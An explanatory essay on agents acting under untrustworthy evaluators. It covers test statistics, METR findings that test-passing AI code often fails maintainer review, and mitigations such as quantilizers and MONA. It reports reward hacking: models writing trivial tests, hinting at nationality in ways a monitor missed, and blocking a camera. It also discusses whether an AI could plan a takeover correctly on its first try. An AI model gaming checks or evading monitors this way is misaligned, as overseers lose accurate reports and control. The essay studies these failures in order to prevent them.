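Suppose the bridge fails with probability f on each crossing, independently. The chance of n crossings without a failure is (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n crossings with no failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, since a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

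The robot should prefer the bridge to the road if the bridge fails on less than 6.7% of crossings. A run of 44 crossings without a failure is enough to show that the failure rate is below this threshold, but supporting the robot's figure of 0.98 would take 149 crossings without a failure.

These numbers are manageable because a fairly high failure rate is acceptable for the robot. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars, which have to meet a much stricter standard. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death.

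| What the test drives should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The estimate in the second row takes so much driving because that level of precision requires about 96 deaths. The distance in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The death rate of safer cars is harder to measure because there are fewer deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show by test-driving alone that their cars are safe enough, and need other methods such as simulation and tests of particular situations. Even then, they expect some uncertainty to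 remain when the cars go on sale.

At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is just short of the smallest number in the deaths column. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over the same distance.

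The record also includes a fatal crash. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* says that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. Whether this counts as a failure of the self-driving system depends on what the trial is meant to measure. The human death rate includes crashes whoever caused them, so a fair comparison would have to include this crash.

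Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. The evidence on more common events is already strong. By Waymo's own figures, crashes with a serious injury or a death were about 95% rarer than for human drivers in the same areas. The IIHS, the American car insurers' research institute, studied 50 million of the driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Cars with so few serious crashes probably also cause fewer deaths, but this is an inference from one kind of failure to another. The bridge example is a reason for caution, since a robot could learn to avoid every pothole without learning to detect rotten timbers.

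### When conditions change

The 3/n rule applies to the conditions of the trial. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge 300 times in dry weather without a failure, so the failure rate in dry weather is at most about 1%. If one trip in ten takes place in the rain, and nobody knows how the bridge behaves when wet, the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

That is above the 6.7% at which the road becomes the better choice. Another thousand crossings in dry weather would hardly lower it, but the owner would learn a good deal from ten in the rain. The robot could also keep to the road when it rains, so that it uses the bridge only in conditions that somebody has tested.

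The same applies to self-driving cars. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on city streets, not freeways, and in cities without significant snow, so its record there is weak evidence about a snowy freeway. In May 2026 the company paused freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although the report on Phoenix found no crashes related to freeway construction. The company had evidently noticed a problem before it showed up in those crash figures.

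Trials may also change what they test. In an earlier version of the bridge example, every crossing by a loaded robot cracked the bridge a little further, so its chance of failing rose each time. The damage from 149 successful crossings may then cause the next one to fail. The 3/n rule doesn't apply here because it assumes the failure rate stays the same. Widespread use can have a similar effect, for instance if one robot tests the bridge but a hundred then cross it every day.

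Someone else may also change the conditions on purpose. If the owner of a toll bridge knows when the robots will test it, he can prop it up for that day.

### Testing until something passes

Trials give an agent another score to choose by, and that score can be too high by luck. Suppose the robot tries each of 1,000 bridges 30 times, and every bridge holds with probability 0.8 on each trial. Each bridge has about a 1 in 800 chance of holding all 30 times, so at least one will probably have a perfect record, and the robot will choose it. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate should be at most about 10%, but it is actually 20%.

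This is the optimizer's curse again, with real trials in place of the evaluator. The rule is correct for a bridge that the robot picked before the trials. For a limit to hold for all 1,000 bridges at once, the chance that it is wrong for any given bridge can be only 0.05/1,000. The limit then becomes ln(20,000)/n, or about 9.9/n, which is 33% for 30 trials. So the robot needs a little over three times as many trials of each bridge to choose from 1,000 with the same assurance.

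A planner that revises its plan after every result needs far more trials. Suppose it proposes a plan, learns only whether the plan passed a fixed set of trials, changes it, and repeats this 30 times. Depending on the results, it could arrive at any of 2^30 (about a billion) plans. The same argument then gives a limit of about 24/n, eight times the original. This is a worst case, because most planners don't use every result to exploit chance features of one set of trials. But a pass in the last round is clearly weaker evidence than a pass in the first.

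If people run a new set of trials on the final plan, the limit is 3/n again, as long as they don't send the planner back for another attempt each time it fails. The trials also have to be new to the planner. Developers have had trouble with this in *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. They compare AI systems by the share of problems each one solves, as judged by automatic tests. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and problems with the tests now limit the benchmark's value as a measure of progress. Contamination means that the problems or their solutions are in the models' training data.

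### Automatic tests and expert reviewers

Even when the problems are new, these tests are only a stand-in for the judgement of the people who maintain a software project. Maintainers want code that they can add to the project, which also requires documentation, a consistent style, and no damage to other parts of the program.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review. An agent based on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including 4 that had passed, and found that none was ready to use.

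METR estimated that the 4 passing solutions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. Three of them did the main job correctly, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Such faults were about as common in solutions that passed the developers' tests as in those that failed. In this small sample, the developers' tests helped show whether the code worked, but not whether it met maintainers' other concerns. METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the developer's own solution online.

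One weakness of this study is that METR's staff judged the code, rather than the projects' maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before. They would have accepted only 68% of these human solutions, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written code by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's code, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

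Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests. Across the five models, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. When maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems, they found that this had happened for only one problem.

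So an agent that keeps revising its code until it passes the tests will tend to overrate the result. Agents may be capable of better work than the study shows, since METR stresses that they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after hearing from reviewers. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and later models may get different results. The gap between the tests' and the maintainers' judgments also seemed to grow over time, as we would expect if AI developers were training their models on automatic tests. But among the models that were the best of their time, the growth was much smaller and not statistically significant, so METR calls this evidence weak.

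### Robots in simulation and in reality

In robotics, real trials are slow and can break the robot, so researchers run most trials in a simulator. They can test how well the simulator stands in for the real environment by running the same control programs in both and comparing the results.

In 2020, Abhishek Kadian, Joanne Truong and colleagues compared simulated and real trials of robots that had to find their way around a room. They scanned a laboratory, built a copy of it in a widely used simulator, and tested several navigation programs in both. With the settings from a public competition, success in the simulator had a correlation of only 0.18 with success in the laboratory. The programs had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator, which let a robot that hit a wall slide along it instead of stopping. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, including the one that allowed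 sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844.

More recent work has tried to replace the hand-built simulator with a learned one. In 2025, Google DeepMind used a video-generating model to predict what two-armed robots would do under eight versions of a control program. It compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots and reported that the model accurately predicted which versions would do better.

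A correct ranking is enough for choosing between plans, but not for deciding whether the best plan is good enough to use. If the simulator gives three plans success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and the real rates are 60%, 50% and 40%, the simulated and real rates correlate perfectly, but an owner who expects nine deliveries out of ten from the best plan will get about six.

A small number of real trials can correct that kind of error. Suppose a plan succeeds 80% of the time in reality. A hundred real trials would estimate this rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the owner also simulates the same hundred situations, and simulation and reality agree in 95 of them, she can get a better estimate. She runs thousands of further simulations, takes their success rate, and adds the average difference (real minus simulated) across the hundred pairs. The standard error is then about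 2.2 percentage points, the same as if she had run 320 real trials.

The method works only for failures common enough to occur in the hundred real trials, so it can't show whether the simulator is right about very rare ones.

### Plans that allow only one attempt

Suppose the villagers want to demolish the old bridge because a new one should be ready by spring. They can't undo the demolition, but they can first close the bridge for a month to see how they manage without it, and the engineers can test their explosives in a quarry. Both trials are reversible or harmless, and they would reveal many of the ways the plan could go wrong. But no trial can establish whether the new bridge will be ready in time.

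In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who build very capable AI have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He accepts that people can solve hard scientific problems when they have decades and can learn from their mistakes. Developers can also learn from weaker AI systems, because they can fix one that fails and try again. But once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, a serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Trials with weaker systems take place under different conditions, because those systems couldn't win a conflict with people. A system that behaved well under those conditions may behave differently once it could win.

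Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, replied in the same year. He agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but disagrees that developers can learn little beforehand. He thinks they can produce many of the relevant failures on a small scale, study them in the laboratory, and learn which remedies work. He sees the larger difficulty as institutional. Nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they go ahead, and it may not be obvious which small-scale failures to study.

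Much of this dispute is about how much the first dangerous use differs from the last safe trial. If developers make systems more capable in small steps, each step resembles the previous one, and most of what they learned should carry over. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if one of those steps changes behaviour abruptly, as when the speeding robot tipped over at the first bend. Trials at lower speeds wouldn't have given its owner much warning, but a model of how the robot balances would have. Understanding why a system behaves well can therefore provide evidence that is missing from its record of good behaviour.

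If the AI made a plan to take control from people, that plan would also have to work the first time, because people would probably shut the AI down or retrain it after a failed attempt. Could a very capable agent get such a plan right by thinking alone?

The case against starts with the limits of prediction. In some systems small errors grow quickly. If the gap between a forecast and reality doubles every hour, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for only about ten more hours. Other problems are predictable in principle but would take too much computation to solve exactly. Engineers often know the physical laws that govern a circuit and still build a prototype, because a simulation detailed enough to replace it would be too slow. A more capable agent would use better approximations, but approximations are sometimes badly wrong. A plan to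 take control would also deserve less trust in its score than most plans, because it would be unlike anything in the agent's experience and the agent would have chosen it from many candidates for scoring highest.

The other side replies that the agent doesn't have to predict everything, because it can choose a plan that avoids the unpredictable parts, correct its course as it goes, and prepare alternatives. Suppose a plan has 30 steps, and the agent's method for each works 94% of the time. The whole plan succeeds only 16% of the time. If the agent has three independent methods for every step and can switch when one fails, the plan succeeds more than 99% of the time.

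That calculation depends heavily on the methods failing independently. Suppose that at each step there is a 3% chance of some mistake in the agent's world model that defeats all three methods at once. The plan then succeeds at most 40% of the time, however many alternatives the agent prepares. Backups protect much better against bad luck than against a false belief on which they all depend. The agent must also be able to notice a failed step and survive it.

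Yudkowsky has long argued that a powerful mind would need far less evidence than people do. In a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, he claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not yet as its leading theory. Three frames of an apple fit Newton's theory as well as Einstein's. The reasoner can work out what each theory implies, but it needs an observation for which they predict different results to find out which is right.

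An agent can make that observation without trying the plan. Astronomers tested Einstein's theory by looking at starlight near the Sun, and the delivery robot can learn about the timbers without driving onto the bridge. A very capable agent could also draw on centuries of records of what people tried, and carry out small experiments that nobody would notice. It might therefore succeed on its first attempt at something that people would need many attempts to get right. But if everything the robot has seen would look the same whether the timbers were sound or rotten, it can't work out which they are by thinking for longer.

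## How can an agent act well with an evaluator it cannot fully trust?

Checks and trials leave some errors undiscovered, and the delivery robot still has to choose a route. It can correct its scores for the optimizer's curse, but the correction is only as good as its estimate of how large the errors are. Researchers have proposed other ways of choosing that do less damage when some scores are badly wrong. These methods don't need a perfect evaluator, but each needs something else, such as a warning that arrives in time or a source of plans that people already trust.

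### Replanning after every step

In *model predictive control*, a method engineers have long used to run chemical plants, the agent makes a plan, carries out only the first action, observes the result, and makes a new plan. Errors in the later part of a plan matter less because the agent usually discards that part. Frequent observation also keeps small prediction errors from building up.

Observation corrects the agent's beliefs about its situation, but usually not its evaluator. A robot that gives no weight to the villagers will keep choosing the same harmful route each time it replans. Replanning also takes more computation and can bring back the optimizer's curse at every step, which Bakshi and Bose suspected was happening to their simulated robots.

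The observation also has to come before any step that the agent can't take back. Suppose the old bridge holds on 80% of trips. On a fraction v of the other trips, the robot sees a sagging beam as it drives up, turns back, and delivers by road after 5 hours, for a utility of 5 instead of −22. Setting out for the bridge is then worth

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (5v − 22(1 − v)) = 2 + 5.4v.

The road is worth 6, so the shortcut is better only if the robot gets a warning on more than about 74% of the trips that would end badly.

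If each new plan is a fixed sequence of actions, its score also leaves out the value of responding to later warnings. Suppose a beam always sags before the bridge fails, so that v is 1 and setting out is worth 7.4. A robot that correctly puts q at 0.8 still scores the shortcut at 2.0 and takes the road, because no fixed plan can include "turn back if a beam sags". To benefit from the warning, the robot has to score policies, which can include such conditions but usually take much more computation to score.

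### Pessimism about uncertain scores

An agent can also distrust scores that rest on little evidence. It then picks the plan with the highest S(p) − u(p), where the penalty u(p) is larger when the score is more uncertain. Suppose the penalty is always at least as large as the error in the score. If the agent chooses p, and p′ is any other plan, then:

V(p) ≥ S(p) − u(p), because the score of p is too high by at most u(p);

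S(p) − u(p) ≥ S(p′) − u(p′), because the agent chose p;

S(p′) − u(p′) ≥ V(p′) − 2u(p′), because the score of p′ is too low by at most u(p′).

So the agent loses at most 2u(p′) compared with p′. Without the penalty, the limit on the loss depended on the largest error over all plans. With the penalty, we can take p′ to be the best plan, and the limit then depends only on the uncertainty about that plan. A robot that knows one good road well will do nearly as well as if it had taken that road, however badly it misjudges the bridges, as long as it penalises the bridges enough.

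Finding the right penalty is difficult. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, addressed this for agents that learn from recordings and can't experiment. Both train an *ensemble*, a group of world models that learn from the same recordings but start from different random settings. The models tend to agree about familiar situations but can disagree about unfamiliar ones. MOPO reduces each predicted reward by an amount that grows with the models' uncertainty. MOReL ends the imagined run with a large penalty as soon as the models disagree too much.

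Suppose five models put the probability that the bridge holds at 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.80. Their scores for the shortcut average 6.32, above the road's 6. If the robot subtracts the scores' standard deviation, 2.17, from the average, the shortcut falls to 4.15 and the robot takes the road. Compared with the shortcut, taking the road gains an average of 4.0 per trip if the true probability is 0.8, but loses 1.4 if it is 0.98.

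That loss is typical of cautious methods. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) point out in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that keeping an agent near behaviour known to be safe also hinders legitimate improvement.

Developers now use similar penalties for language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method, BSPO, that discourages answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, because the model's scores for such answers are the least reliable. According to the survey, developers need to both repair the reward signal and limit the optimiser, since limiting the optimiser doesn't fix a bad signal and even a repaired signal can fail under very strong optimisation.

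Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. If all five learned from the same outdated inspection report, they may all give the rotten bridge a score of 0.98, and the penalty for it is then zero. Disagreement also understates errors that are partly shared. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.9 comes from a shared mistake and 0.1 is its own. The standard deviation among the models' scores is then typically 0.32, while the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.96, three times as large. Adding models hardly helps, because averaging reduces only the separate errors.

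A wide search makes this worse. The penalty lowers the scores of plans that the models disagree about, so the plans left at the top include those that every model overrates. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues studied this in language models trained against ensembles of reward models. The ensembles reduced exploitation, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but didn't eliminate it, because the members sometimes made similar mistakes.

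### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which, unlike pessimism, doesn't require any idea of which scores are unreliable. It starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each plan the probability that some trusted source would choose it. For the robot, that source could be experienced human couriers. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score, keeps the highest-scored ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and draws one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. With 1,000 equally likely courier routes and q = 0.01, it would pick at random from the ten with the highest scores.

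*Embedded Agency* gives the intuition with the example of a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely fine. But if the evaluator gives the rotten apple the highest score, an agent that always takes the highest-scored apple will get the rotten one.

Let B(p) be the probability of a plan under the base distribution, Q(p) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(p) the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer discards some plans and scales up the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so Q(p) is never more than B(p)/q. Therefore

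Σ Q(p) · c(p) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(p) · c(p),

and **the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base**. If couriers cause a disaster on one trip in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one on at most one trip in ten thousand. This holds even if the evaluator gives its highest scores to the disastrous plans. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, she also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

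Best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scored of n plans drawn from the base, has a similar guarantee. It makes no plan more than n times as likely as it was under the base, so best-of-100 has the same limit as q = 0.01. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies a version for language models that adds a penalty only when the model gives an answer more than M times as often as it normally would. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has a weight of at least 1, exceeding this limit never raises the score by more than the penalty, and the best strategy is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

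A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is only about as selective as an agent that picks the best of 100 courier routes, so it will seldom find a brilliant route that couriers almost never take. Lowering q makes it more selective but weakens the guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on what the evaluator leaves out. Suppose it misses a benefit of 1 on 99% of courier routes, perhaps from couriers carrying news to the villages, and damage of 99 on the other 1%. These effects average to zero, so the couriers look harmless overall. But if the damaging routes get the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks one of them and loses 99.

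*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when such losses are possible. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have a known limit. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the base gives any guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either copying the base or maximising the score gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between does worse.

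Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car had to get out of a valley, but its score rewarded being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning. In a pinball game, the agent could earn points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as undesirable. The base distributions came from 901, 3,835 and 380 recordings of people playing.

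In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the misleading score exploited it, and quantilizers did better. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, was substantially better at hopping than simple imitation of all the recordings, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory offered a useful guarantee only in pinball, where a strict quantilizer has little to learn from because the top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games.

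Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If the robot's chance of disaster is one in ten thousand per trip, it has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster over 10,000 independent deliveries, compared with 1% for couriers making the same number. The risk grows further if the robot quantilizes each action separately. With q = 0.1, a sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become nearly certain. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the robot then has to search through far more options, because there are far more plans than actions.

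Turner objects that someone has to choose the base distribution and q, and that a suitable q may not exist. Suppose the base makes all 10^30 possible plans equally likely and only one delivers the parcel. To have a reasonable chance of choosing it, the quantilizer needs a q of about 10^−30. The guarantee then allows up to 10^30 times the harm of the base, which is too high a limit to be useful. A base of human plans is much better, but it requires enough records of people doing the task, and those people must rarely have caused serious harm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns about its environment.

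### Aiming for enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose score reaches a threshold. It doesn't need to seek the highest score, which can help a lot when very high scores are mostly errors. However, the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan it carries out. MIRI notes that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since doing so is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. A quantilizer avoids building one if that plan is very unlikely under its base distribution.

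Choosing at random among plans that score high enough doesn't solve the problem either. Turner argues that many of these plans might involve building a dangerous AI. He grants that if scores have a maximum, some good plans may reach it, but he expects many bad plans to reach it too. If good plans are rare, most of the plans that pass may be bad, as with an unreliable checker.

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, replaces the threshold with a target called an aspiration. The agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal the target, whereas a satisficer would also accept any higher amount. For each state, the agent uses its world model to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from there. It then mixes actions so that the expected total matches the target, and adjusts the target to the new state after each step.

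In one of the project's examples, an agent goes shopping for apples. At the market it can buy 3 or 6. The bus gets it there in time with probability 2/3, and otherwise it comes home with nothing. If it takes the bus, it can therefore expect between 2 and 4 apples. Suppose its target is the midpoint, 3. If it reaches the market, it aims for the midpoint again, now 4.5, by buying 3 or 6 with equal probability. Overall it expects 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples.

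The project proves that this method hits any achievable target on average if the world model's predictions are right. If the bus actually arrives in time on only a third of trips, the agent gets an average of 1.5 apples, half of what it aimed for. The agent also depends on whatever counts the apples, since overrated plans can meet its target just as well as accurately rated ones.

An agent can also meet a target for an average through extreme outcomes. In the project's example, an agent has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet this target by choosing at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. But many policies usually meet the same target, so designers can add criteria, such as avoiding large changes to the environment. Much of the agent's safety then depends on those criteria.

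### Training on approval instead of outcomes

An agent can learn a plan that exploits its evaluator even if it never explicitly compares plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that come later. If a delivery robot can get rewarded twice for the same delivery by first parking in front of a camera, training reinforces the parking.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They train each action on

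immediate reward + approval,

and ignore all later rewards. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects, made without seeing what happens next. The overseer can be a person, a learned model or a formula. The agent can still learn long plans, but training gives it no reason to prepare a trick whose payoff comes later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

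In one experiment, a small Gemini language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too easy. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better, although both methods used the same rewards. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

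Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't catch these hints. In one case, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its results.

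In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed results that the original researchers had released for a neural-network version. The agent cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs. The MONA agent had a perfect overseer, whose approval came from a policy already known to behave well.

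Heath then trained new agents with learned overseers. In the best case the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath gave the agents at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the poor results to too little training. An agent that has learned so little may not have learned to cheat either, so this is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

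The overseer also mustn't judge an action by its actual results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, which read the rewritten application. The agent learned to influence the copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent also still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

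The drawback of MONA is that training won't reward a brilliant move whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a mistake. They prove that an agent trained with MONA can improve on an expert if the approval for each action matches how well the expert would actually do from there. But the agent would usually get less measured reward than an ordinarily trained one. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems were weak enough for developers to detect and correct most cheating.

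### What each method needs to know

| Method | What someone must already know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Warnings will come before any irreversible step | The evaluator prefers a harmful plan at every step |
| Pessimism | Which scores are unreliable | All the models share an error |
| Quantilizer | A source of plans that is useful and rarely harmful | Harm adds up over many choices |
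| Satisficer | A score that good plans reach and few bad ones do | Most of the acceptable plans are overrated |
| Aspiration-based agent | An accurate world model and a suitable target | Harmful plans meet the target too |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step in advance | A single step misleads the overseer |

All of these methods need knowledge from somewhere, but it doesn't have to be knowledge of the particular error. Suppose the timbers look sound from the bank and every model and overseer has relied on the same outdated report. Replanning, pessimism and MONA then give the robot no reason to avoid the bridge. A quantilizer might still help if the couriers avoid old bridges out of habit, even if none of them knows what is wrong with this one. If they take the bridge on one trip in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it on at most one trip in ten, while an agent that picks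 the highest score takes it every time.

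## Would an agent that cares about results, not scores, avoid the problem?

Most of the methods in the last section keep an agent that searches for high scores and try to limit the damage. In 2022, Alex Turner proposed changing what the agent wants. He calls it *grader-optimisation* when an agent's only or main aim is a high score from an evaluator. He thinks nobody should build such an agent, and that designers should instead try to build one that cares about deliveries, diamonds, or whatever else the scores stand for.

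### Turner's argument

His example is an AI system that should make diamonds. It consists of an *actor*, which proposes plans, and a *grader*, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The argument has five steps:

1. The designers succeed in giving the actor the motive they intended, so it wants plans with high grades and nothing else.
2. The grader is wrong about some of the plans that the actor could propose. A few of these get an enormous grade but produce no diamonds.
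3. The actor prefers those plans, because it values diamonds only as a way of getting high grades.
4. As the actor becomes more capable, it understands the grader better and finds such plans more easily.
5. The system therefore keeps making diamonds only if the grader gives its highest grade to an honest plan, whatever else the actor thinks of.

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more capable than the actor. He also rejects the common reply that checking a plan is easier than writing one, because he thinks this stops being true when the writer knows how the checker works and designs the plan to deceive it. His later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* adds that robust grading is unnecessary and unnatural as well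 as extremely hard.

The grader can be a mathematical function that gives every sequence of actions an expected utility, or a rule such as "how highly Albert Einstein would rate this plan if he thought about it". It does not have to be a person or machine that the actor could bribe or damage. The actor looks for a plan that gets a high score, without changing the function.

The argument is about what the finished agent wants, so designers may still use grades in training, for instance by rewarding an agent whenever it touches a diamond. Turner thinks that rewards shape an agent's habits of thought, and that an agent can learn from rewards without coming to want them.

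He makes a similar objection to any agent that scores every possible plan and carries out the best. Such an agent may have no wish to fool its evaluator, but it considers every plan, including those that would. He gives three examples:

| How a plan gets its score | A plan that could fool this evaluator |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities study the plan for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds they expect | One that impairs their judgement, so that they stop early and write down a huge number |
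| A model predicts the world in 100 years, and a formula counts the diamonds | One that produces a lot of diamonds only around that date, or whose results the model predicts wrongly |
| A human-like concept of "diamond" responds to the predicted future | One that produces objects which trigger the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

A correspondent pointed out an exception. If the evaluator scores sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way as 1, and everything else as 0, the agent will sit and chew in exactly that way. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim. He now said that nobody knows how to design such an agent to find a plan that does what its designers want but that they couldn't have specified themselves.

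Even the narrower claim is too strong for closed problems. In the toy-block puzzles, a program can check exactly whether a plan reaches the goal, so even a planner that finds plans nobody could have written can't pass the check without reaching the goal. Turner lists noughts and crosses, along with petting dogs and planting flowers, among the goals for which he expects graders to fail. Including noughts and crosses makes sense only if the actor can do things outside the game, such as persuading the judge that it has won. His argument is about agents with a wide choice of real-world actions and an evaluator that can misjudge those actions.

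### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner explains the difference with a parable. A mother wants her son to take school seriously, and she can give him one of two motives. *Evaluation-child* cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while *value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first, both children work hard. Evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them, and while he is young, hard work is the best way he knows to get a high rating. Later he learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher and, without noticing, gives slightly higher ratings to plans in which he spends time near the teacher. So he starts spending time near the teacher and works a little less.

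Years later, he understands her well enough to find stranger plans. If he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He might also design another AI to persuade her. He never has to show his real mother the blackboard, because he chooses plans by his model's rating.

Value-child becomes just as clever, but he has no use for the scribbles, because he predicts that they wouldn't make him work any harder.

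### Choosing a plan without wanting the score

Value-child still compares plans, so he needs some way of judging them. Turner distinguishes planning from grader-optimisation by motive. Suppose someone thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun. He has used an evaluator, but his goal is a good day. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. A plan that sounded wonderful because of a flaw in his judgement would then fully satisfy that goal.

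Turner also describes value-child's first morning at school. His friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in his maths lesson and learn less, so he looks for an excuse, asks one of them about a homework problem, and walks away. He never asks which plan he would later rate as involving the most hard work.

Turner thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, which he calls *shards*, rather than a function that the agent maximises. Someone who values sweets may have separate habits of picking up any they see, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating when they hear the word. They would still value sweets without the last habit. But a grader that misjudges a single plan can ruin the result if the actor finds that plan. Turner concludes that values can be imperfect in ways that a grader can't.

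This contrast is weaker than it looks. Steve Byrnes pointed out that a grader might compare each plan with a billion patterns and average the results, so losing a few patterns would hardly change its grades. Tolerance for missing pieces depends on the evaluator's design, and a set of values can also lack something important.

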